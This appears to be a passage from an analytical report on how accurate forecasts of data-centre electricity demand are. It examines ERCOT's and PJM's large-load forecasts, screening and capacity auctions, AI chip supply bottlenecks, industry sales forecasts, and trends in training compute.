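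A change of method explains much of the jump. ERCOT had previously used historical data to scale down what utilities reported, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025). The preliminary forecast included the utilities' large-load data at the direction of state lawmakers, who passed Senate Bill 6, a law on large loads, in 2025 (Utility Dive). Peak-load figures that Texas RE presented in February 2026 reached 127,905 MW in 2029, less than half of the preliminary forecast for that year.

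Most of the requests were at an early stage. In April 2026, ERCOT had applications to connect 445.8 GW by 2033. For 321 GW of these, or 72%, nobody had submitted a technical study. Another 93.7 GW were under review, and 22 GW had met the main requirements. A further 3.2 GW had permission to start but were not yet operating, and only 5.9 GW, about 1%, were running.

ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, called the forecast "higher than expected future load growth" when it came out. ERCOT described it as a snapshot for planning and "not a prediction of what will be built", drawing the familiar distinction between projections and forecasts. It also told its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, that it had concerns about using the figures to study the grid's reliability, because many projects might not appear on time, at full size or at all (Texas Scorecard).

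The preliminary forecast implied a peak of 112 GW in summer 2026, while ERCOT's separate estimate for that summer was 90.5 to 98 GW. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that load reached a record 91 GW on 22 July. The preliminary forecast was therefore 23% too high after about three months. It implied a rise of 26.5 GW above the 2023 record, and the actual rise was 5.5 GW.

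A hotter summer would have raised peak load and narrowed the gap somewhat, but even the top of ERCOT's own range was 14 GW below the preliminary figure. The outcome was near the bottom of that range, so ERCOT's more cautious estimate was, if anything, slightly high too.

### Measuring past projects or screening new ones

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to correct the figures. One was to scale down the forecast using a measured realisation rate. ERCOT would take the data centres and cryptocurrency mines that utilities had said in a 2025 survey would start by 1 March 2026, and find out how many had started.

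This method is attractive because it uses outcomes, so the rate reflects duplicates and cancellations without anyone having to estimate them separately. But the rate counts only load that starts by the deadline. Suppose utilities expected 10 GW by March, but 5 GW started on time, 3 GW will start a year later and 2 GW never will. The measured rate is 50%, but 80% of the load will eventually arrive. Applying 50% to the forecast for 2032 would treat late projects as cancelled.

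Projects due within a year of the survey are also likely to be further along than those due in 2032, so the rate could be too high for the later years. The two errors have opposite effects, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which is larger.

ERCOT recommended its other option, which relies on a new process called Batch Zero. Until 2026, ERCOT reviewed large loads one at a time. Under Batch Zero, it studies them together to see how much power the grid can deliver to each site. ERCOT first sorts the requests. A "base load" has completed enough studies to keep its full allocation. A "studied load" will get whatever amount ERCOT finds, in the joint study, that the grid can serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. ERCOT leaves the remaining projects for a later batch.

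On 18 June the commission chose to base the forecast on the Batch Zero base load. Commissioners argued that this would ground planning in actual numbers and that the process had gone through extensive public comment (ERCOT). The table shows the preliminary sorting as of 28 July, from *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to Texas legislators (Vegas, 2026).

| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 |
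| Base or studied load, not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Total | 688 | 498 |

Screening removes most of the requests. Adding all 65 GW of base load to the summer's 91 GW peak would give 156 GW, less than half of April's figure for 2032. This sum is rough, because some of the base load is already running and because it leaves out studied loads and ordinary growth. In late July, ERCOT was forecasting that demand would double by 2032 rather than quadruple (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*).

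But the sorting shows how far a project has got through the paperwork, not how likely it is to open. A base-load project can still lose its tenant, start two years late or draw only 70% of its allocation. In June, ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify as base or studied load, but by late July about 205 GW was eligible.

The commission treated the two methods as alternatives, but they correct for different errors and would work better together. ERCOT could use Batch Zero to decide which projects to count, then apply a realisation rate measured on similar projects to the load of those it counts. If projects making up 80% of the 65 GW opened and drew 70% of their allocation, the load would be about 36 GW.

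### The Texas audit

The adjusted forecast was due in mid-August. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify every data centre in the connection process before letting any proceed. ERCOT postponed both the final sorting and the forecast, reasoning that a forecast based on verified projects would be more accurate. A month later, it sent utilities a conditional sorting (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). ERCOT's verification report is due on 10 December 2026, a week before the commission meets to discuss it.

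In the meantime, for a national reliability assessment, ERCOT submitted a placeholder that combined its forecast of ordinary demand with the large loads from the previous year's adjusted forecast.

The audit is a good test of how much a developer's word is worth. To count as base load, a project that has not yet started may have to show, depending on its category, that it has:

- ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive;
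- signed contracts with builders;
- confirmed who will use the power;
- obtained local approvals;
- posted financial security.

For most of these, ERCOT's rules had required only a formal declaration by the developer. Developers may have to provide purchase orders, contracts, bank statements and permits for the audit. ERCOT also planned to inspect some of the sites due to start before April 2027 (ERCOT).

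Developers must also disclose any "substantially similar" connection requests, which addresses the problem of duplicates. ERCOT can compare these disclosures within Texas, but it has no easy way to check whether a developer has also requested a connection for the same project in Ohio or Virginia.

ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers must supply to show how their sites will behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable at first. This early result is hard to interpret because speculators might well submit poor models, but so might serious developers who rushed to meet a July deadline under new rules.

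Whether such rules deter speculation depends on what a place in the queue is worth. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* estimates that a year's delay costs a site with 100,000 GPUs about $2.1 billion. If a second application reduces the chance of that delay by one percentage point, it is worth about $21 million to the developer, so a $100,000 application fee would not deter the developer from filing it.

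A refundable deposit may not deter duplicate requests much either. Suppose the utility asks for $50,000 per megawatt (an invented figure). For a site that draws about 150 MW, the deposit is $7.5 million, which at 8% interest costs the developer $600,000 a year. Even losing the whole deposit would cost less than the $21 million. Requiring proof of a building contract and a customer is probably a stronger deterrent, because a developer can't cheaply sign binding contracts for the same data centre in three places.

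Stricter rules for large loads would also give developers a reason to split up large projects to stay below the threshold, though nothing suggests they have been doing so. Medium loads don't go through the Batch Zero verification. In April the list included 157 medium data centres and cryptocurrency mines totalling 8,766 MW, an average of 56 MW each. ERCOT is collecting information about them for a separate review.

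The governor's order stopped some projects that were almost ready. ERCOT had paused final approval for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, which affected 17 sites due to start by the end of 2026. They had completed every other step and planned to reach 6,608 MW within five years. Their delay will lower the realisation rate for reasons that have nothing to do with developers' intentions. (It can't explain the forecast's miss in July, because the pause began in August.)

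### PJM's discounts

PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, covering the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest. It estimates that about 40% of the country's data centres, measured by load, were in its area in 2025. PJM also collects large-load figures from utilities, but it discounts them before they enter the forecast. Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, sets out the rules:

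1. PJM labels a project "firm" if the customer has signed a service or construction commitment, and "non-firm" otherwise.
2. It assumes that a data centre takes at least three years to go from opening to full demand.
3. It assumes that a data centre draws 70% of the capacity it requested, unless the utility has data that support another figure.
4. In most zones, it counts non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and halves them from then on.
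5. It reduces the non-firm total further if the result would be too large a share of national projections.

A firm project that requests 1,000 MW therefore adds 700 MW to the forecast once it reaches full demand. A non-firm project of the same size adds nothing before 2030 and at most 350 MW afterwards. PJM considered the combined non-firm requests far too large to fit any plausible national total. The outside projections it consulted supported growth of up to about 30 GW in its area between 2025 and 2030.

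PJM also looks for load that its economic models already include. It left out a battery factory in the Chicago area and a manufacturing project that the utility Duke had submitted, because forecasts of industrial output should already cover them. Checking for duplicate applications would not find this kind of double counting.

The 50% discount is a round number, and PJM applies it to many zones with very different customers. For American Electric Power, PJM accepted the non-firm total as submitted, because it was already less than half the volume of requests the company was receiving. The general approach still seems sensible, since a rough discount for uncommitted projects is likely to be closer to the truth than counting all of them or none.

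### PJM's first accuracy report

In May 2026, PJM published its first report comparing forecast and actual large loads. The table shows the July 2025 peaks for the four zones that have both figures (PJM, 2026).

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | −11% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | +2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago area) | 546 | 623 | −12% |
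| Public Service Electric and Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | +13% |
| All four | 7,566 | 8,167 | −7% |

PJM also forecast 169 MW in four other zones, for which the charts show no actual load. Adding this to the forecast total makes it 5% too low instead of 7%, but the forecast then covers eight zones while the actual load covers only four.

Data centres thus used more power than PJM had forecast, so forecasts of this kind are not always inflated. But this was an easy test. PJM publishes its forecasts in January, so this one was made only six months ahead, when most of the load was probably already running. The error is weak evidence of how accurate the forecast for 2030 will be, because that forecast depends on projects that developers had barely started in 2025.

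PJM also expects the share of its large load in Dominion's zone to fall from 68% in July 2025 to 36% in 2030. Dominion has served data centres for many years and can check its assumptions against their past demand, but much of the growth is forecast for zones where utilities have little or no such history.

The result also does not show that the discounts Mooney describes are justified, because they applied to the 2026 forecast and the test was of the 2025 one. If the 2025 forecast, made before those discounts, was already too low six months ahead, treating non-firm projects more strictly could make near-term forecasts even lower. The forecast would omit data centres that sign late and build quickly until they had signed.

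Maryland's consumer advocate welcomed the report but sent PJM a list of questions (Sussler 2026, *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*). Some concern the measurements. Sussler asked whether PJM had adjusted the figures for weather, whether all utilities metered large loads in the same way, and whether the reported peaks occurred at the same time as the whole grid's peak. If one zone's data centres peak at 2,000 MW at three o'clock and another's at 1,000 MW at six, adding the two peaks gives 3,000 MW, which is more than the grid ever has to supply to them at once.

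It was also unclear whether the metered load came from the same projects as the forecast load. If developers cancel 500 MW of expected projects and existing sites use 500 MW more than expected, the forecast total is still correct, even though the utility misjudged the new projects. The forecast for 2030 depends on that judgement. Sussler therefore wanted PJM to report cancellations, delays, how quickly sites increased their demand and what share of their contracted capacity they used.

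Confidentiality limits what PJM can publish, so it withheld the actual load for Baltimore, which came from a single customer. Boyd (2026) adds in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the utilities supply the actual figures themselves and that the older forecasts may include more than data centres. PJM plans to repeat the report every May, and comparisons using forecasts made two, three and four years ahead will be much more informative than the first one.

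### How auctions turn a forecast into a bill

In PJM's area, a high forecast can cost customers money even if nobody builds a power station because of it. PJM holds capacity auctions, normally three years ahead, in which owners of power stations offer to be available in a given year. PJM bases the amount it needs on its forecast of peak load, plus a reserve. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays all the owners whose offers it accepted the price at which supply meets demand.

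Suppose PJM needs 140 GW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, which comes to $5.1 billion a year. PJM then adds 10 GW of expected data centres to its forecast. Few spare power stations are left and new ones take years to build, so the price rises to $250 and the annual cost of 150 GW is $13.7 billion. A 7% increase in the forecast has raised the bill by 168%, because the higher price applies to all the capacity and not only to the extra 10 GW.

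The auction fixes these payments before the year begins. If the data centres do not arrive, customers still owe the $13.7 billion, and there are fewer large customers to share it. The surplus capacity makes blackouts less likely and may lower the price of electricity itself, but these benefits are unlikely to be worth an extra $8.6 billion a year to customers. If the forecast is too low, the auction buys too little capacity and the grid may run short.

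The distinction between firm and non-firm load matters so much in PJM because, as Mooney states, only firm projects may affect the capacity auction. Texas has no such auction, so an inflated forecast there mainly distorts plans for power lines and assessments of whether the state will have enough power.

Utilities can later revise these forecasts by large amounts. In 2026 Exelon, which owns the utilities serving Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, cut the load it rated as "high probability" by 40%. PJM initially aimed to buy 6,800 MW of new generating capacity for data centres in an emergency "backstop" purchase. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

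The purchase can fall by 91% when forecast need falls by only about 4%, because the purchase is a small difference between two large numbers, like demand for OPEC's oil in the 1980 models. For example, if a grid is forecast to need 150 GW and have 143.2 GW, it is 6.8 GW short. Lowering the forecast need by about 4% leaves it only 0.6 GW short.

The episode also shows why waiting can be worthwhile. If PJM had bought the full 6,800 MW before the revision, it could have committed customers to paying for power stations that were no longer needed under the newer forecasts. Waiting also carries a risk, since data centres without enough generation to support them may have to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

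### How much contracts prove

Utilities' best answer to critics is that nobody expects every application to lead to a data centre, but customers who have signed contracts and paid for equipment are real, and utilities have a duty to serve them. For the next year or two, the evidence mostly supports the utilities. Dominion's forecast is no higher than the demand of projects with signed agreements, and its actual load in 2025 was above the forecast. In Texas, the 17 sites that ERCOT paused were clearly more than proposals on paper.

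The Houston utility CenterPoint is an example of the confidence this gives utilities. It expected 50% load growth by the end of 2029, mostly from data centres, and thought 14 GW of its projects would probably qualify for Texas's Batch Zero (Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). A utility that earns a return on what it builds has reason to welcome such growth. This incentive doesn't mean the customers don't exist, but it is a reason to check their contracts.

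A contract usually sets the most power that a customer may take, but is less specific about how much the customer will use or when. Developers can also cancel if the penalty is smaller than the expected loss from going ahead. PJM classed all the data-centre projects that Exelon submitted in 2025 as firm because each had a construction commitment and a deposit. Exelon's "high probability" category may not cover the same projects, but its cut to that category makes it harder to assume that screened load won't be revised.

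Signed contracts also cover a smaller share of the large loads expected in later years. In the figures that Texas RE presented, they covered 64% of those expected in 2026 but 41% of those expected in 2030. The rest had only a letter from a utility officer vouching for the project.

Under a Texas rule that took effect in March 2026, ERCOT's forecasts after 2026 will include only large loads with a signed connection agreement that meets set conditions (ERCOT). This should remove most of the speculative requests, but it may make the forecasts too low instead of too high. The 2030 figures include 19.6 GW under contract and 28.2 GW supported only by letters. If all the contracted load and half of the rest appeared, the total would be 33.7 GW. A forecast would then be 42% too high if it counted both groups in full and 42% too low if it counted only contracts.

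The underestimate would be hard to notice at first, because each year's forecast would look sound for the near future and rise as more customers signed. Forecasters would then repeatedly raise their figures for later years, as happened with solar power. A forecast that counts only signed customers is of little use for deciding where to put transmission lines, because they take so long to build. PJM halves uncommitted load after 2030, which at least leaves some room for customers who have not yet signed.

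Adding up regional forecasts can reveal excesses that are invisible in any one region. In 2025, the consulting firm Grid Strategies added up the forecasts of American utilities and grid operators and got 166 GW of growth in peak load by 2030. It judged that the data-centre part was about 25 GW too high. ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026 showed 192 GW of growth by 2029 in Texas alone, more than Grid Strategies had found for the whole country by 2030.

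If the 25 GW estimate is right, the national forecasts were inflated by much less than the lists of requests. That is plausible, because many forecasters had already discounted the requests before Grid Strategies added them up. But the estimate is a judgement about the future, and it will take until 2030 to find out whether the remaining 141 GW appears.

Some of that load may not appear even if the demand is genuine. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics estimated that over 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030 (Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). A developer that can't get power in Texas may build elsewhere, put up its own gas plant or wait. The Texas forecast would be too high in each case, but only waiting would reduce national electricity use in 2030.

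Chip supply provides another check on the total, because a developer can request power at three sites but can install each accelerator at only one. Buyers can duplicate chip orders too, so shipments are a better guide than orders.

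## Forecasts of AI chip supply

An accelerator passes through several factories before it reaches a data centre, and a shortage at any of them delays the finished chip. Forecasts of AI chip supply therefore depend on how quickly several industries can expand together and on whether their customers' orders reflect real demand.

### From wafer to server

An AI accelerator combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic with data. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production, makes the logic dies on discs of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging, and other companies build the finished accelerators into servers.

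Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and package them about 8 weeks before. A new wafer or memory factory typically takes two to four years to build and equip. Packaging capacity has expanded faster, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Server assembly capacity can usually grow within months, unless a component runs short.

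Since every accelerator needs all three inputs, the scarcest one sets output:

accelerators = smallest of (logic supply, memory supply, packaging supply)

Suppose there is enough logic for 12 million accelerators, memory for 10 million and packaging for 8 million. Packaging then limits output to 8 million. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output rises only to 10 million, because memory becomes the limit. A forecast that output would double to 16 million would be 60% too high.

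Something similar happened in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became the limit as TSMC expanded packaging capacity, and the memory shortage should last through 2027. New chip designs worsen the shortage by using more memory per chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the earlier H200, so memory output has to double to keep the number of chips the same.

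Advanced logic may be the next constraint on AI chip supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, so they could still get more logic by outbidding phone makers. This would get harder as their share grew, because doubling their use would take about a seventh of other customers' wafers at a 12% share but two thirds at a 40% share.

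### Chip sales in a bust and a boom

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organisation of chip makers, forecasts worldwide sales of all chips twice a year. The table compares some of its forecasts with later figures, in billions of dollars.

| Forecast made in | Year | Forecast | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 2023 | 680 | 527 | +29% |
| November 2022 | 2023 | 557 | 527 | +6% |
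| December 2024 | 2025 | 697 | 792 | −12% |
| December 2025 | 2026 | 975 | 1,803 (estimate) | −46% |
| June 2026 | 2026 | 1,511 | 1,803 (estimate) | −16% |

The forecasts were too high in the bust and too low in the boom, so no single correction would have helped. In June 2022, a forecast that 2023 sales would equal 2021's $556 billion would have been only 5% too high. In December 2025, a no-change forecast would have been further below the 2026 figure than the WSTS forecast was. The industry has also failed to predict larger downturns. In late 2000, the American Semiconductor Industry Association expected sales to grow by more than 20% in 2001, but they fell by 32%.

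The huge error for 2026 comes mostly from memory. 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) reports that WSTS now expects memory sales to rise by 345% in 2026, to $1.02 trillion, and sales of logic chips by 55%. In June, WSTS expected memory sales of just over $800 billion, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年全球半导体市场规模预计突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), so memory accounts for about three quarters of the upward revision since then.

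Factories could not have made over four times as much memory in a year, so most of the increase in memory revenue must come from higher prices. Gartner (2026), a research firm, also points to memory prices, and expects sales of all other chips to grow by only 22%. A shortage of memory, like a shortage of oil, mainly raises the price. Anyone who took the doubling of chip revenue to mean twice as many chips would badly overestimate how much electricity the chips need.

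### Nvidia and its largest customers

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. In May 2023, financial analysts expected Nvidia's total revenue to be about $7.2 billion for the quarter ending in July. Nvidia then forecast $11 billion and took in $13.5 billion, so the analysts' estimate was 47% too low less than three months before the quarter ended.

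Nvidia publishes a forecast of its total revenue about a month into each quarter. The table compares four of these forecasts with the company's reported results, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter to | Nvidia's forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 8.1 | 6.7 | +21% |
| July 2023 | 11.0 | 13.5 | −19% |
| July 2024 | 28.0 | 30.0 | −7% |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | −4% |

The last three errors are in the same direction, but they may be deliberate. Investors punish a company that misses its own forecast, so managers have a reason to forecast low. The error in the first row is a better warning, because Nvidia had every reason to avoid it. Sales of graphics cards for video games had collapsed within weeks.

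The spending plans of Nvidia's customers have also been both too high and too low. In October 2022, Meta planned to invest $34–39 billion in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion, so the middle of its range was 30% too high. In February 2025, Google's parent Alphabet planned to invest about $75 billion that year but spent about $91 billion, so its plan was 18% too low. Both companies controlled their own budgets, and their plans were still off by 18 to 30% over roughly a year. An outside analyst forecasting chip demand for 2030 is unlikely to be more accurate.

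### How orders exaggerate demand

Orders for chips usually swing more than sales of the products that contain them. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, because a small movement of the hand makes the end of a whip move a long way. It arises even if every company behaves sensibly:

orders = sales + change in the stock the company wants to hold

Suppose a server maker sells 100 servers a month and keeps two months' worth of chips in stock. If sales rise to 110 and the company expects them to stay there, it orders 110 sets of chips to replace what it sold and 20 more to enlarge its stock, so its orders rise by 30%. The chip maker follows the same rule for its materials, so when its sales rise to 130 sets, it orders materials for 190, an increase of 90%.

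The next month, server sales stay at 110. The server maker has enough stock, so it orders only 110 sets. The chip maker now has too much material and orders just 70. Orders to its suppliers have nearly doubled and then fallen by 63%, although server sales never declined.

Shortages lead customers to order more chips than they need. If a supplier is delivering only half of what each customer asks for, a customer who needs 100 chips will ask for 200, or place the same order with two suppliers. Orders therefore peak just before supply catches up and customers cancel the excess.

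Cisco, which makes network equipment, is the best-known case. In 2000 it was short of components and built up stock to meet its customers' orders. In the quarter to April 2001 its sales fell by 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. The 2022–23 downturn was milder overall but hit some suppliers hard. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from gaming fell from $3.6 billion to $1.6 billion in half a year as shops and distributors ran down their stocks. Worldwide chip sales fell by 8% in 2023, but sales of memory, which accounts for most of the current boom, fell by almost 30%.

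The AI supply chain has some protection against hidden stock and duplicate orders. A few large companies buy most of the accelerators and install them in their own data centres, so fewer distributors hold stock that outsiders cannot see. Many commitments also last for years. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power through long-term contracts (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Memory buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which they would be unlikely to do if they were placing duplicate orders.

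But having so few buyers makes each one's decisions matter more. If five companies buy equal amounts and one halves its orders, total demand falls by 10%. The buyers could also easily cut back together, since they follow the same news about AI and compete for the same customers. Their finances are increasingly stretched, too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or outside money to keep expanding.

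Long contracts probably reduce monthly swings in orders but not the risk of one large fall. They also determine who would bear the loss, as the take-or-pay contracts did for the Washington nuclear plants. If an AI developer can't pay for computing power it has reserved, the cloud company still owns the chips.

### Counting the computing power sold

Epoch AI estimates how many chips manufacturers ship each quarter. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly revenue among chip types, using the company's comments about its sales, and divides each share by the chip's estimated price. It then converts the counts into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. Each does about 2.5 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so they count as 1.37 million H100s.

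*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and companies rushed to buy it after the release of ChatGPT.

In January, Epoch AI had estimated a faster rate, 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022, so the estimate included the 2023 surge. The two estimates describe different periods, but the choice between them greatly affects a forecast. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies sales by 36, and growth of 2.5-fold multiplies them by 16.

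Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter to July. A single quarter can also be a poor guide to the trend. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it supplies to Google rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and the total computing power shipped doubled (You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

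Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of the underlying estimates 90% intervals that extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. These errors distort the growth rate only if they change over time. If Epoch AI's assumed prices are always 20% too high, it undercounts every quarter by the same percentage, and the growth rate is still correct. Misjudging how quickly customers switch to a new chip, however, would distort it.

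For electricity forecasts, the more important point is that computing power grows much faster than the power the chips draw. Adding up Epoch AI's figures for all the manufacturers it covers gives the following changes from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025:

| Measure of quarterly sales | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | +20% |
| Rated power of those chips | About double |
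| Computing power | 2.9 times |

The power figure leaves out an older Amazon chip, so the real increase was slightly smaller. A utility would overestimate load growth if it assumed that load would double every nine months along with computing capacity, and would underestimate it if it assumed that load would grow only as fast as the number of chips.

The pace also depends on how much buyers can spend. *Venkat Somala*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's work, puts the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, spending on chips has to rise by about 68% a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year. Buyers who already invest more than their operating cash flow can't keep that up for long unless their revenue grows about as fast. But the record of chip forecasts gives no reason to think anyone can predict which year growth will slow.

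### Export controls

Governments can change the chip market faster than manufacturers can. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia designed less powerful chips to comply, and these made up about 15% of its sales while they were legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. Sales of one of them, the H20, then fell abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025, 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third.

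No trend in past sales would have predicted that. But the total computing power sold worldwide kept growing, because demand elsewhere exceeded supply. The same happened with memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, and new American rules then closed off that market. The four large American chip designers took nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025. While chips are scarce, export controls mainly change where chips go, which may increase American electricity demand. If supply ever exceeds demand, losing a large market would also reduce total sales.

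Export controls also limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. That forecast depends on how long the controls last. Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, was due to go on sale in China in 2026.

### The London Economics check

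A shortage of chips could be grounds for doubting utilities' load forecasts. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) made that argument in July 2025, in four steps:

1. The consultants added up data-centre forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of American generating capacity. These implied growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
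2. They estimated that each new AI chip adds about 1.5 kW of load in 2025 and 1.75 kW in 2030, including cooling and other equipment.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. They assumed that world production would rise from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030, or 10.7% a year. The chips made from 2025 to 2030 would support 63 GW.

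For the electricity load forecasts to be right, American data centres would need 90% of the world's new AI chips. Consultants put the country's current share at less than half and concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the study, which warns against building power plants and gas pipelines for data centres that may never come. That is a reason to check the numbers, but several of the consultants' choices favoured the utilities. They used the low case when a forecaster published more than one, and added nothing for the quarter of the country without data. Their figure for power per chip also looks sound. The chips in Epoch AI's data for the first nine months of 2025 had an average rating of 0.72 kW, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' total rating, or about 1.4 kW per chip.

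The last step is the weak one, because the consultants took their growth rates from forecasts for the whole chip industry, such as sales revenue and wafer capacity. AI chips were a small part of that industry, so they could grow much faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of it. The consultants assumed that output would rise by 32% from 2023 to 2025, but packaging capacity, the bottleneck for much of that time, rose nearly fivefold. Their starting figure also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

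Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers sold about 7.7 million AI chips in the first nine months of 2025. The consultants had forecast 5.1 million for the whole year, and their figure for 2030 was barely higher than Epoch AI's nine-month total. The counts are not quite comparable. The consultants' source put Nvidia's 2023 shipments at 3.76 million data-centre GPUs, but Epoch AI estimates only 1.3 million, probably because it leaves out smaller models. Comparing power avoids most of this problem. The chips sold in those nine months were enough for about 11 GW of data centres, whereas the consultants' figures imply 7.7 GW for all of 2025.

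Even if sales had stayed at their level in the third quarter of 2025, the world would still produce enough chips from 2025 to 2030 to use about 100 GW. The 57 GW in the American forecasts would be 57% of that, or about 74% if the quarter of the country missing from those forecasts grew at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar share for the United States so far, with 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ending up there, according to customs records. The consultants' estimate of the share was lower partly because it used Nvidia's sales by country, which are based on customers' billing addresses rather than where the chips are.

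Some new chips will replace old ones and add no load, which raises the share of new chips the United States would need. Others will wait months for a building or a grid connection. If production stayed flat, these replacements and delays could make the forecasts look somewhat too high again, but production has kept growing. The consultants' other evidence, such as developers filing duplicate connection requests, doesn't depend on chip supply, so it still holds.

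Chip supply is also a poor test of forecasts several years ahead, because the result depends heavily on assumed growth. If the chips supplied in 2025 are enough for 15 GW and annual supply grows by 10% a year, the total supplied from 2025 through 2030 is enough for 116 GW. With growth of 50% a year, it is enough for 312 GW. The same 57 GW would be 49% of the first total and 18% of the second. The limit is much firmer for the next year or two, because the factories that will make those chips already exist or are under construction.

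## Forecasts of training compute

Chip supply sets an upper limit on training runs, but the largest runs have grown much faster than chip supply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 2.5-fold for the computing power of chips sold. Developers have done this by using a larger share of the world's chips in a single run and by making runs longer. Neither can increase indefinitely, so forecasters have to judge which sources of growth will last.

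### Money, chips and time

Replacing the number and speed of the chips with their cost turns the earlier identity for training compute into:

training compute = cost of the cluster × computing power per dollar × run length × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Together with the 49% yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar, this implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. That is close to the measured rate, although the figures cover different years and the match is partly luck. The cost of a run already reflects its length, because a longer run uses more chip-hours. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which means the cost of the cluster has grown 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 and then by 1.4 would count longer runs twice and give 7.3-fold growth.

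Run length will probably stop growing first. Developers choose chips and methods when a run begins, so a long run finishes with outdated ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that must end on a given date achieves the most when it lasts 1/g years. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level. Combined with the 49% improvement in chips, this gives a g of about 1.5 and a best run length of about eight months.

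Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at about nine months, and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). EPRI cites an older estimate of 14 to 15 months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will slow from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year, unless developers enlarge their clusters faster to compensate.

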